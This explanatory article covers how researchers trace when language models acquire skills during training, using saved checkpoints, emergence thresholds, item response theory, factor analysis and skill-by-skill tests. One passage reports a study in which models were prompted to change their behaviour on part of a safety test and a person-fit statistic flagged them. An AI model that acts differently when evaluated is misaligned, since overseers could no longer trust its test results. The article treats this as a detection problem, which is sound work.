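# Tracing which skills a language model acquires during training

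## Checkpoints, skills and why an average score can hide one

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, over days or weeks. During training, the model becomes able to add, translate or write code without being programmed to. To find out when each ability appears, researchers save copies of the model as it trains and test each one. The tests are useful to developers because a skill that stalls may point to a gap in the training data. A few abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, are also dangerous, and developers would much rather discover them during training than after release.

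### Training and its saved copies

Training starts with pretraining, the longest stage. The model reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and after each batch the training program changes the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The loss measures how badly the model predicts:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

The sum runs over N tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, and perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. Post-training later uses example answers, comparisons between answers, and rewards to train the model to follow instructions.

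*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes both stages in unusual detail for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. Ai2 trained the model on 5.5 trillion tokens of mostly natural text, then on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and instructions, and then on another 100 billion that included many long documents. This took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine more.

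A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters at one point in training. Developers keep checkpoints mostly so they can go back to the last good copy when a machine fails or the loss suddenly jumps. Anyone who has a checkpoint can also test the model as it was at that point. Most developers publish only the final model, so outside researchers depend on a handful of model families whose developers also released intermediate checkpoints.

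The oldest of these still in wide use is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight model sizes on the same text in the same order, so differences between sizes cannot come from the data. They saved each model at the start, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) reran small Pythia models with nine new seeds each (a seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting parameters) and found training largely stable across seeds.

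*LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) describes the first two models from the LLM360 project for fully open models, Amber and Crystal (first released as CrystalCoder), which have about 7 billion parameters each. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team scaled the approach up to 65 billion parameters with K2, which is unrelated to the Chinese model Kimi K2. The team saved 360 checkpoints in the first stage of training but uploaded only 120, because each takes up more than 100 gigabytes. *K2-V2* (2025) presents a 70-billion-parameter successor pretrained on about 12 trillion tokens, again with its training history.

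*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) introduced Ai2's earlier OLMo 2 family, whose checkpoints are public in the *OLMo* repository at intervals of 1,000 steps or less. In March 2026 Ai2 (2026) added Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 154 per model |
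| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million | 300 billion | 154 per run, about 7,000 new ones in all |
| Amber | 7 billion | 1.26 trillion | 360 |
| Crystal | 7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 143 |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 140 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | up to 6 trillion | at least one every 1,000 steps |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | up to 5.9 trillion, plus later stages | all intermediate checkpoints |

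None of these models is close to the strongest systems of late 2026, so researchers can only extrapolate from them to those systems. Reruns also have limits. Ai2 restarted its 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from the same initial checkpoint to get more checkpoints from the first 37,000 steps. According to the notes to *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, the new checkpoints differ slightly from those of the original run because large-scale training is not perfectly repeatable.

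### Testing one checkpoint

A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so it may well follow a bare question with more questions. Testers therefore put a few solved examples before the new question and end the prompt with "Answer:", so that the natural continuation is an answer. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for making scores comparable, fixes five such examples for each of ten common tests.

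One sample question asks what the Earth's core mostly consists of (basalt, iron, magma or quartz), and a tester can present it to a model in two formats. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the four options as A to D, and the tester checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability. In the cloze format (a fill-in-the-blank test), the prompt leaves the options out. The tester places each option after "Answer:" and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the words. This puts long answers at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. One correction divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters. Another compares the answer's probability with and without the question, ln[P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer:")], which helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase.

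The choice between lettered and cloze formats can greatly change when a skill seems to appear. Gu and colleagues followed an Ai2 model with 7 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In the lettered format, the model stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens and then began to improve. In the cloze format, it was above chance much earlier. The improvement at 400 billion tokens therefore largely reflects the model learning to answer by letter, not acquiring knowledge of law or biology. Late in training, the lettered format gives the higher scores. Llama 3 70B, a finished model from Meta, scored 93.7% on a set of hard school science questions with letters and 69.0% with cloze. OLMES runs both formats and keeps the better score. After post-training, a tester can give the model an instruction and read its reply, but an early checkpoint would fail that test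 whatever it had learned.

When a model has to write its own answer, it is usually scored by exact match, which gives credit only if the text is identical to the correct answer. If the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 5% but a wrong answer is still more likely, accuracy does not change. Ettinger and colleagues therefore score small models, which perform at chance on mathematics and code, by bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. In the example, the negative logarithm falls from 6.6 bits to 4.3, so progress is visible well before the first correct answer. Researchers disagree about whether sudden jumps in accuracy are only a product of all-or-nothing scoring such as exact match.

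### What counts as a skill, and when it has arrived

In testing, a skill is whatever a given set of test questions, or items, requires. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, wrote 91 small tasks that test skills in roughly this sense. One asks for "running" given "run"; another asks how many apples change hands in a sentence. The researchers do not claim that a model computes in these units, and that caution seems right. If the items allow a shortcut, a model can score high by learning the shortcut instead of the intended skill. The definition also treats every item in the set alike, whereas the two-parameter model of item response theory allows items to differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong models from weak ones.

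The emergence point is the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a threshold. Writing a(t) for accuracy at checkpoint t, there are two versions in use:

- fixed threshold: the first t with a(t) > θ, where θ is, for example, 50% or 80%
- relative threshold: the first t with a(t) ≥ α × (the model's best accuracy on that task), where α is a fraction such as one half

Fixed and relative thresholds can disagree about whether a model has acquired a skill. If α is one half, the relative threshold counts a weak model whose accuracy peaks at 10% as having "acquired" the skill when it reaches 5%, while a model that peaks at 90% has to reach 45%. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that the order of skills was far more consistent across models under fixed thresholds, and they suspect this is the reason. A relative threshold also can't provide a warning during training, because a model's best accuracy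 isn't known until the run is over.

The date when a skill appears is only approximate. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints per model over at most the first trillion tokens. Spread evenly over a full trillion, the checkpoints would be 50 billion tokens apart, though the paper gives a spacing of roughly 20 billion. A skill could appear anywhere between two checkpoints. Small test sets add random error. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 40% has about a one in eight chance of getting at least 11 of 20 items right and so passing a 50% threshold. Because the definition uses the first crossing, this error tends to make the date too early. Requiring two consecutive checkpoints above the threshold would help, but it would also delay detection.

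### How an average swallows a skill

During a training run, developers mostly watch the loss and a few broad benchmarks. Both are averages over items that need very different skills. If a new skill improves the prediction of one token in 10,000 and cuts the loss on those tokens by 2, the overall loss falls by only 0.0002, which is hard to notice on a curve that is already falling. A benchmark score can also hide changes in individual skills. Liu, Sun and colleagues give GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, as a typical example, because a stalled score could be due to weak arithmetic, planning over several steps or reading.

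The size of the effect is easy to work out. Take a benchmark of 1,000 items, 20 of which need some skill S. Between two checkpoints accuracy on those 20 goes from 0 to 80%, and nothing else changes. The model gets 16 more items right, so the total rises by 1.6 percentage points. Now compare this with the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the one an endless supply of similar questions would give. For accuracy p on n items it is

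√(p(1 − p)/n)

which for a score near 50% on 1,000 items comes to √(0.25/1000) = 0.0158, or 1.6 points. The model has gone from hopeless to competent at S, and the total has moved by one standard error. On the 20 items alone, the standard error at 80% is about 9 points, against a rise of 80. The evidence was in the answers all along, and averaging diluted it by a factor of 50.

This slightly understates how well the average can detect the change, because both checkpoints answer the same 1,000 questions and some of the luck cancels when one compares them. But if about 100 of the remaining 980 answers change between the two checkpoints, at random and in either direction, the total will typically shift by about 10 items, or 1 point, and the extra 16 still do not stand out much. Ettinger and colleagues had a similar problem with BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, and dropped it because models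 tended to swing between favouring the more common answer and favouring the rarer one.

A longer test reduces the noise, but its average can still hide a change in one skill. MMLU has 14,042 questions, which brings the standard error down to about 0.4 points. Each of its 57 subjects counts for 1.75% of the usual average, so a model that went from guessing (25%) to 80% in one subject would gain just under 1 point overall. That gain is large enough to see, but the average would rise by about as much if every subject improved by 1 point. Gains in some skills can also cancel losses in others. When Liu, Qiao and colleagues ran all 360 Amber checkpoints through four tests, two scores rose throughout, MMLU fell before it rose, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, drifted downward.

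Developers have good reason to want a steady average score, but dropping noisy tests to get one can make a rare skill harder to detect. Ettinger and colleagues removed CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a piece of code will do, from their combined coding score because it was too noisy, even though they thought it measured something relevant that their other tests did not. That is sensible for choosing between two training recipes, but a developer looking for one particular ability would have to keep watching the separate score.

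### What an early warning has to deliver

Scoring each skill separately keeps a new skill from being diluted in an average. It does not by itself give advance warning, because a test of skill S passes its threshold only when the model already has S. The test can detect S before the average benchmark does and still be too late to be useful. Advance warning requires an earlier sign, perhaps a simpler skill that S depends on or a change inside the model. Three things determine how useful such a sign is.

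Lead time is how far the alarm comes before the capability, measured in tokens, computing power or days. It has to be long enough for someone to act. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in about 44 days, so a lead of 50 billion tokens would have lasted roughly ten hours. Later in the same project, it took about twelve hours to evaluate, merge and confirm the checkpoints from a single step of post-training.

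A miss is a capability that appears without setting off an alarm. It can happen by chance or because the test format was poorly chosen. A tester who used only lettered multiple-choice questions, for example, would have found nothing in Ai2's model for its first 400 billion tokens. False alarms increase with the number of tests. Testing 91 tasks at 20 checkpoints gives 1,820 chances for one, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per test would produce about 18 in a single run. Lowering the alarm threshold gives earlier warnings and fewer misses but more false alarms, and a developer who has to pause an expensive run for each one will soon start ignoring them. Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest, as a future application, that their tasks could show whether a model is developing ahead of or behind the usual schedule. Only tests on new training runs can show how often such a schedule would raise the alarm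 in time and how often it would raise a false one.

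## Estimating ability from single answers with item response theory

An average score gives every question the same weight, so a right answer to a trivial question counts as much as a right answer to one that almost no model can solve. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, corrects for this. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is from a table of right and wrong answers. Researchers now treat language models as the test-takers. When they apply IRT to checkpoints, they get a much steadier training curve from far fewer questions, but the standard version mostly doesn't help them notice new skills.

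### The two-parameter model

Let P be the probability that a model answers a given item correctly. P cannot rise in a straight line with ability, because the line would eventually pass 1. The odds, P/(1 − P), can take any positive value, and their logarithm can take any value at all. IRT therefore makes the log-odds a straight line:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

Solving for P gives the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL:

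P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is one half. The discrimination a sets how sharply that chance changes around b. On an item with a = 2 and b = 1, a model at θ = 0 succeeds 12% of the time and a model at θ = 2 succeeds 88% of the time. With a = 0.5, the same two models would succeed 38% and 62% of the time, so the item would hardly separate them. The scale has no natural zero, since adding 5 to every θ and b leaves the chances of success unchanged. By convention, zero is usually the average ability of the models used for fitting, and one unit is their standard deviation.

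The simpler Rasch model gives all items the same discrimination. A three-parameter version adds a floor c for lucky guesses, P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), with c near 0.25 for a question with four options. Estimating more parameters requires more test-takers, and there are far fewer language models to test than students taking school exams. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, used 172 models and found that neither model with more parameters predicted held-out answers better than Rasch. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, preferred the 2PL for their 192 models and eight safety benchmarks because discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark. However, their estimates were fragile. When they split the models into two halves, the 25 items of one benchmark that discriminated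 most in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding a prior, an assumption that pulls extreme values towards the middle, raised this to 68%.

The model also assumes local independence: once θ is known, the answer to one item carries no further information about the answer to another. This lets a tester multiply the probabilities of the single answers. With u = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the likelihood of a whole answer sheet is

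L(θ) = Π P^u (1 − P)^(1 − u)

and the ability estimate is the θ that makes L largest, usually after multiplying by a prior. Items that share something besides general ability break the assumption. Suppose 20 items all need the same rare skill. When a model picks it up, many of the 20 answers flip together, although θ has barely moved. In this framework a new skill is a breach of local independence, and the 2PL has no parameter in which to record it.

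### Why the useful items change as training proceeds

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer locates θ. For any right-or-wrong outcome it equals (dP/dθ)²/(P(1 − P)). In the 2PL the slope dP/dθ is aP(1 − P), so the information simplifies to

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

For the item with a = 2 and b = 1, this gives:

| Ability θ | P(correct) | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
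| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

Under local independence, information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1/√(total information). A standard error of 0.3 therefore needs a total of about 11. Eleven items like this one would be enough for a checkpoint at θ = 1, but a checkpoint at θ = −1 would need 157, because it gets nearly all of them wrong and predictable answers provide very little information. Easier items would measure its ability far more efficiently. As training raises θ, the most informative items shift from easy to hard, so any fixed short test measures ability poorly during part of the run.

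Computerized adaptive testing responds by choosing the items during the test:

1. Start from a provisional ability, typically the average.
2. Work out the information of every unused item at that ability, and ask the item with the most.
3. Re-estimate the ability from all answers so far.
4. Repeat until the test reaches a set number of items or the standard error falls below a target.

Suppose the prior is standard normal and the first item has a = 2 and b = 0. A wrong answer moves the estimate from 0 to −0.52. If the next item has a = 2 and b = −0.5, a right answer raises the estimate to −0.16. Two checkpoints will usually answer different items, but their abilities remain comparable because all the difficulties lie on one scale. Both the estimates and the comparisons between them therefore depend on having the right difficulties.

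### Fluid Benchmarking

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to published training runs. They evaluated 61 to 94 evenly spaced checkpoints from each of six models (Amber, the first OLMo, OLMo 2, two sizes of Pythia, and K2) on six benchmarks. MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and ARC Challenge (hard school science questions) test mainly knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, while HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense. The evaluation covered 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark, with more than 13 million single answers.

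Hofmann and colleagues estimated the item parameters from the results of 102 other models on a public leaderboard. They left out relatives of the six test models, models with post-training, and all intermediate checkpoints. They fitted a separate 2PL model for each benchmark, then compared the resulting adaptive test with other ways of shortening or improving a benchmark. Anchor Points picks representative items by clustering. tinyBenchmarks and metabench use IRT but give every model the same items. The researchers also used SMART for a harder subset of ARC Challenge and MAGI for a harder subset of MMLU. Finally, they tried random items, scored by either plain accuracy or IRT ability.

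They judged each method on three measures:

- Validity is the distance between a checkpoint's predicted rank on one benchmark and its actual rank on another that tests the same thing, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU.
- Variance is the total variation of the training curve: the sum of all its ups and downs divided by its net change from first to last checkpoint. A perfectly steady climb scores about 1.
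- Saturation is the rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and their scores. It equals 1 if the curve never turns back.

In each cell below, the first number belongs to the rival method and the second to Fluid Benchmarking with the same number of items.

| Rival method | Items | Rank distance (lower is better) | Total variation (lower is better) | Rank correlation (higher is better) |
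|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 10 | 20.0 / 10.1 | 28.3 / 10.7 | 0.48 / 0.76 |
| Anchor Points | 50 | 15.2 / 8.8 | 19.1 / 6.5 | 0.62 / 0.86 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 / 8.7 | 30.5 / 6.1 | 0.69 / 0.85 |
| metabench | 143 | 8.7 / 8.6 | 17.9 / 5.5 | 0.79 / 0.85 |
| SMART | 460 | 15.9 / 14.0 | 10.0 / 2.8 | 0.88 / 0.97 |
| MAGI | 1,848 | 14.5 / 8.3 | 20.4 / 4.8 | 0.64 / 0.77 |
| Random, accuracy | 10 | 20.0 / 10.1 | 29.0 / 10.7 | 0.47 / 0.76 |
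| Random, accuracy | 500 | 9.1 / 8.3 | 10.2 / 4.9 | 0.79 / 0.88 |
| Random, IRT ability | 10 | 14.1 / 10.1 | 18.2 / 10.7 | 0.48 / 0.76 |
| Random, IRT ability | 500 | 8.4 / 8.3 | 10.9 / 4.9 | 0.85 / 0.88 |

Fluid Benchmarking does best in every comparison, but by widely varying margins. Most of the gain in validity comes from scoring by ability, and with several hundred items, how they are chosen hardly matters for validity. The steadier curve comes mainly from adaptive selection, since with 500 random items, IRT scoring alone gives slightly more variation than plain accuracy. Adaptive selection also avoids questions with wrong answer keys, because they tend to have low discrimination. A test of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average with random selection and 0.01 with adaptive selection.

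With 500 items, the adaptive test had a lower total variation (4.9) than accuracy on the complete benchmarks (23.8). The 23.8 is strange, because 500 random items scored only 10.2 and a longer test should be less noisy. A likely reason is that total variation is divided by net change, so the ratio becomes very large when a model ends a run almost where it began, and a few such cases can dominate the mean. The direction of the result is convincing, but the exact ratios are less reliable.

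Developers can use estimated ability to detect progress that accuracy misses. During the last 30% of OLMo 2's training, its accuracy on HellaSwag fluctuated around one level while its estimated ability kept rising. Developers can also stop testing once the estimate is precise enough, which for the first OLMo took about 20 items at the start of training and more than 80 midway through. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applies a similar stopping rule to models after training, using item parameters from more than 3,000 models.

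### What a single ability number leaves out

A smooth curve helps show whether a run is healthy. But smoothness can be a drawback when looking for a new skill, because total variation counts every reversal as noise, including real reversals on part of the test.

The 2PL pools the answers in a specific way. Setting the slope of ln L to zero shows that, without a prior, the best θ satisfies

Σ a·u = Σ a·P(θ)

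The answers affect the ability estimate only through the number of right answers, weighted by discrimination. So if the items discriminate equally well, a checkpoint that gains 16 right answers on items needing one new skill gets the same ability estimate as one that gains 16 scattered across the test. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that a 2PL also gives a language model with higher ability a higher predicted chance of answering correctly on every item. A 2PL therefore cannot represent one language model as better than another at chemistry but worse at law.

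Adaptive selection makes the problem worse. If strong and weak models in the fitting set are about equally likely to have some skill, the items that need it get a low discrimination, a, and an item's information grows with the square of a. An item with a = 0.3 provides at most about 0.02 units of information, compared with a maximum of 1 for an item with a = 2, so the procedure will almost never select it. The procedure will also rarely give hard items to an early checkpoint, even though the checkpoint might have learned one of them out of order. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of shortened benchmarks, likewise lists missed skill-specific behaviour as a failure mode of Fluid Benchmarking.

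When Hofmann and colleagues fitted one IRT model across all six benchmarks, Amber's estimated ability rose even though its TruthfulQA score fell, because the fit gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. They therefore estimated a separate ability for each benchmark. But a benchmark such as MMLU still mixes dozens of subjects, so a single estimate can hide a decline in one of them in the same way.

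The obvious remedy is to give each model several abilities and each item a separate weight for each ability. Hofmann and colleagues tried this with two to five abilities per benchmark. These versions did not fit the data consistently better, and they report worse results overall. This does not show that checkpoints have only one ability, because all 102 models in the study had finished training. Finished models that are good at one part of a benchmark tend to be good at the rest, so adding a second ability explains little more of the data.

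*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) reports the opposite result, using 574 test runs of a data-analysis agent that its developers kept changing. A multidimensional 2PL was the most accurate of the methods compared and predicted the full score to within about 1 point from 200 questions. Successive versions of one system are more like checkpoints than the models on a leaderboard are. However, predicting the overall score well does not establish that the separate dimensions correspond to skills.

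### Factor analysis of finished models

Factor analysis looks for groups of tasks on which the same models do well. It writes each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus noise:

score of model i on task j = λ_j1·θ_i1 + λ_j2·θ_i2 + … + noise

The weights λ, called loadings, show which tasks belong together. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors explained 82% of the variation. Instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, differences that would partly cancel in an average score. However, 29 models are very few for this method, and the factors fit the data poorly by standard measures.

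*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks to eight factors, among them long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. The factors barely changed when the team removed a random 30% of the models. A tester can run a new model on 12 tasks and compute its eight factor scores by least squares. Doing this at every checkpoint would produce a training curve for each factor instead of a single overall curve.

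The number of factors depends heavily on the sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor explaining 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one explaining almost 70%, with room for two more. On the safety benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, one factor explained only 47% and three explained 77%. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that a dominant general factor often merely reflects model size, because bigger models do better on everything and so all scores rise and fall together.

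The confound would probably be worse for checkpoints. In a single run, nearly every score rises with training, so the first factor would mostly measure how long the model has trained. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) fits each benchmark's trend over release dates, subtracts it, and analyses what remains. The same correction might work for checkpoints, with training tokens in place of dates. The remainder would then show which tasks had moved ahead of the general improvement.

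A deeper limitation is that factors come from differences between models. A skill that all the finished models have, or that none of them has, produces no differences, so their factors can't show when a model learns it during training. Maimon and colleagues also used only instruction-tuned models, so a developer would have to redo the analysis before applying it to pretraining checkpoints.

### Cognitive diagnosis: a yes or no for every skill

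Cognitive diagnosis models, another tool from education, start from a list of named skills. *From Scores to Skills* (2025) applies them to financial language models and explains that each test-taker has a profile with one entry per skill, 1 if mastered and 0 if not. A table called the Q-matrix records which skills each item needs. In the simplest version, known as DINA, a test-taker with all the required skills answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the probability of a slip. A test-taker missing any of them answers correctly with probability g, by guessing. If an item needs both arithmetic and careful reading, with s = 0.1 and g = 0.25, a test-taker who has mastered both has a 90% chance of answering correctly, and one who has mastered only arithmetic has a 25% chance.

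This model is the closest fit for identifying which skill is new. Applying it to a series of checkpoints would give a profile for each one, and a change from 0 to 1 would show when the language model acquired that skill. It also handles items that need several skills, where a plain score per skill cannot show which missing skill caused a failure.

The Q-matrix records which skills each question needs. Experts have traditionally built it by hand, and *Curriculum Brain* (2026) calls this step the real barrier to wide use. *SkillEval* (2026) uses a language model to list each question's skills, then merges similar skills into 100 clusters. The average cluster had about 139 questions, but 36% had fewer than ten, and the standard error of a score on ten questions can reach 16 points. Computation is also an obstacle, because K skills allow 2^K profiles, or over a million for 20 skills. *Scalable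 Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the text of the questions to help fit a statistical model at that scale.

Researchers seem to have used these methods only on finished models so far. The mathematics also allows their use on checkpoints, but classifying a skill as either mastered or not mastered is a poor fit for one that improves gradually. The methods can also diagnose only the skills that someone has listed.

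### Right answers that the ability does not predict

A tester can also keep the single ability and look at where its predictions fail. For a group of items that need skill S, the natural statistic is

z = (right answers − ΣP)/√(ΣP(1 − P))

If IRT predicts that a checkpoint of a given ability has a 10% chance of answering each of 20 items that test one skill, the expected number of right answers is 2, with a standard deviation of 1.34. Six right answers, an accuracy of only 30%, would be about three standard deviations above that. But if the whole model had improved until its predicted chance was also 30%, six right answers would be exactly as expected. IRT can therefore separate a jump in one skill from general progress, which the score on the 20 items alone can't do.

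Person-fit statistics apply the same logic to a whole answer sheet. They compare the likelihood of the actual answers with the likelihood expected at the estimated ability, and flag a test-taker who fails easy items but passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extra cautious on part of a safety test, imitating a model that changes its behaviour during evaluation. Their statistic caught at least 80% of these cases but also flagged 10% of normal models. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about nine of 94 ordinary checkpoints on each benchmark.

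An odd answer pattern can also have a mundane cause. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), a study of medical benchmarks, found that most weak models that got several very hard questions right had abnormal answer patterns, which it attributes to sensitivity to question format. Test questions that leaked into the training data would produce much the same pattern. An abnormal pattern is therefore a reason to inspect the items. LSIRM could help because it places models and items on a common map and lets the distance between them change the odds of a correct answer. A checkpoint moving towards one cluster of items would suggest inspecting that cluster.

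### Do the difficulties hold for half-trained models?

All these predictions rely on item difficulties, which Fluid Benchmarking estimates from models that have completed training. If different items are hard for partly trained models, answers that differ from the predictions will reflect inaccurate difficulty estimates.

Some evidence suggests that items keep a similar order of difficulty across models. *RIDE* (2025) fitted difficulties on 35 models, added two weaker ones, and found the order almost unchanged. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) got a stable order from as few as a quarter of its models. But even a weak finished model has been through a whole training run, so neither result establishes that the order holds during training. Liu, Sun and colleagues found a consistent order of skills across models, which is more direct evidence, although it concerns whole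 tasks rather than single items.

Other findings suggest that item difficulties change during training. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) compares two groups of benchmark items on which models score about the same at early checkpoints. The scores then separate in 34 of 36 settings, by about 7 points on average. This is limited evidence against fixed difficulties, because models can score near chance early on even when items differ in difficulty, and adjusting for average difficulty halved the gap.

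In controlled experiments, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) identifies a phase in which models compare two things by how often their names occur in text. Asked whether France or Kazakhstan has the larger area, a model in this phase would tend to pick France, which is far smaller but mentioned far more often. Accuracy on that question would fall below chance before it rose. In a 2PL model with positive discrimination, the chance of success can only rise with ability, so no values of a and b can fit such an item.

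The test format also distorts ability estimates. Lettered MMLU questions are hard for finished models mostly because of their subject matter, but they were hard for Ai2's early checkpoints because the answer had to be given as a letter. The 2PL model also has no floor for guessing, so lucky answers can inflate its ability estimates early in training, when checkpoints are only guessing.

Fitting the difficulties on checkpoints avoids much of this. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) did so with 6,612 checkpoints of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 data mixtures. They fitted the item parameters on five mixtures and then estimated abilities for the other 20, using 50 questions per benchmark. They scored each answer by the probability that the model assigned to the correct option, instead of marking it right or wrong. In simulations, this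 scoring needed only two test-takers to recover the Rasch difficulties almost perfectly, while right-or-wrong scoring needed at least 64. However, the simulated probabilities had very little noise, which makes the method look better than it would with noisier data.

The aim was to predict which data mixture would give the best 1-billion-parameter model. The new method matched the best existing one on three benchmarks and beat its rivals on four. It found no usable trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where nearly all items were estimated to be equally hard, leaving an adaptive test little to choose from. Abilities estimated on the easier half of a benchmark also predicted the average training curve on the harder half, which suggests that the order of difficulty carries over between training mixtures, at least for small models. Truong and colleagues warn that difficulties from one test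 set-up may not suit another. Their checkpoints would allow a more direct check by fitting the same items separately on early and late checkpoints and seeing which items change position in the order of difficulty.

Hofmann and colleagues note that items failed by every model in a calibration set all receive practically the same maximum difficulty, so the scale cannot distinguish between them. If a developer trained a model stronger than any before it, most of its new skills would appear on those items.

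## Skill-by-skill tests run on published checkpoints

Testing each skill on its own avoids the problem item response theory has with new skills, if someone first sorts the questions by skill. The tester gives each checkpoint the same questions and plots a separate curve for each skill. Researchers have done this for single words, grammar, school mathematics and facts, using the public model families or small models of their own. They mostly observe training without changing it, so their curves can show when a score rose but give only limited evidence of why.

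### How a question gets its skill label

Some test designers start from the skill and write questions to fit it. BLiMP, a test of English grammar, has 67 classes of 1,000 sentence pairs each. The sentences in each pair differ in one point of grammar, and a model passes if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Others borrow a classification from experts. MathCAMPS, a mathematics test, sorts its problems by the Common Core, the school standards that most US states have adopted. For example, the code K.OA.A.5 stands for the kindergarten standard of adding and subtracting within 5.

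The easiest method is to have a language model read existing questions and name the skills they require, as in *SkillEval*. This works on any benchmark, but the questions weren't written to require only the named skill, and a model can overlook a way to answer without that skill as easily as a person can.

Expert labels can describe something that the test doesn't measure. *LittleLearner* (2026) compares a model whose training text stops at US fifth-grade material with one trained on unfiltered text. The two scored about the same on sixth-grade problems, where the restricted model would be expected to fall behind. Two of the sixth-grade standards cover fluent arithmetic and division by the standard written method, but MathCAMPS checks only the final answer, so a model can pass using any method, without the skill that the label describes.

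Questions written to test a particular skill can also be flawed. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) examines a BLiMP class on verbs that take no object. One pair sets "Robert has saluted" against the ungrammatical "Robert has gone to". "Gone to" is a very common phrase, while "saluted" is a rare word. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a lower value means the words were more expected. A calculation based only on how often neighbouring words occur together gives a perplexity of 5,112 for the differing part of the grammatical sentence and 84 for that of the ungrammatical one. Many pairs in the class have this imbalance, so a low score on the class may reflect word frequency more than grammar. A tester can check for this by running a simple model that uses only word-pair counts on the same questions. If that model scores very high or very low, the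 tester needs to recheck the skill label.

### From single words to school mathematics

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked learning at the finest scale, that of individual tokens. They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times with different seeds and saved 222 checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint they measured the model's surprisal, −log₂ P(token), in bits, on one million tokens of new text. They fitted a smooth curve to each token's surprisal and dated its acquisition to the point where the curve first got halfway from chance to its lowest value. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, chance is 15.6 bits, so a token whose curve reaches a low of 3.6 bits counts as acquired at 9.6 bits, when the model gives it a probability of only about 1 in 780.

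This threshold is relative, so it can give an acquisition date for something the model never learned. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that were very improbable given the words just before them but were among the earliest 1% "acquired". For 96% of them, surprisal never improved on chance by more than 5%. It dipped slightly at the start of training, and they counted as acquired once it had covered half of that small drop.

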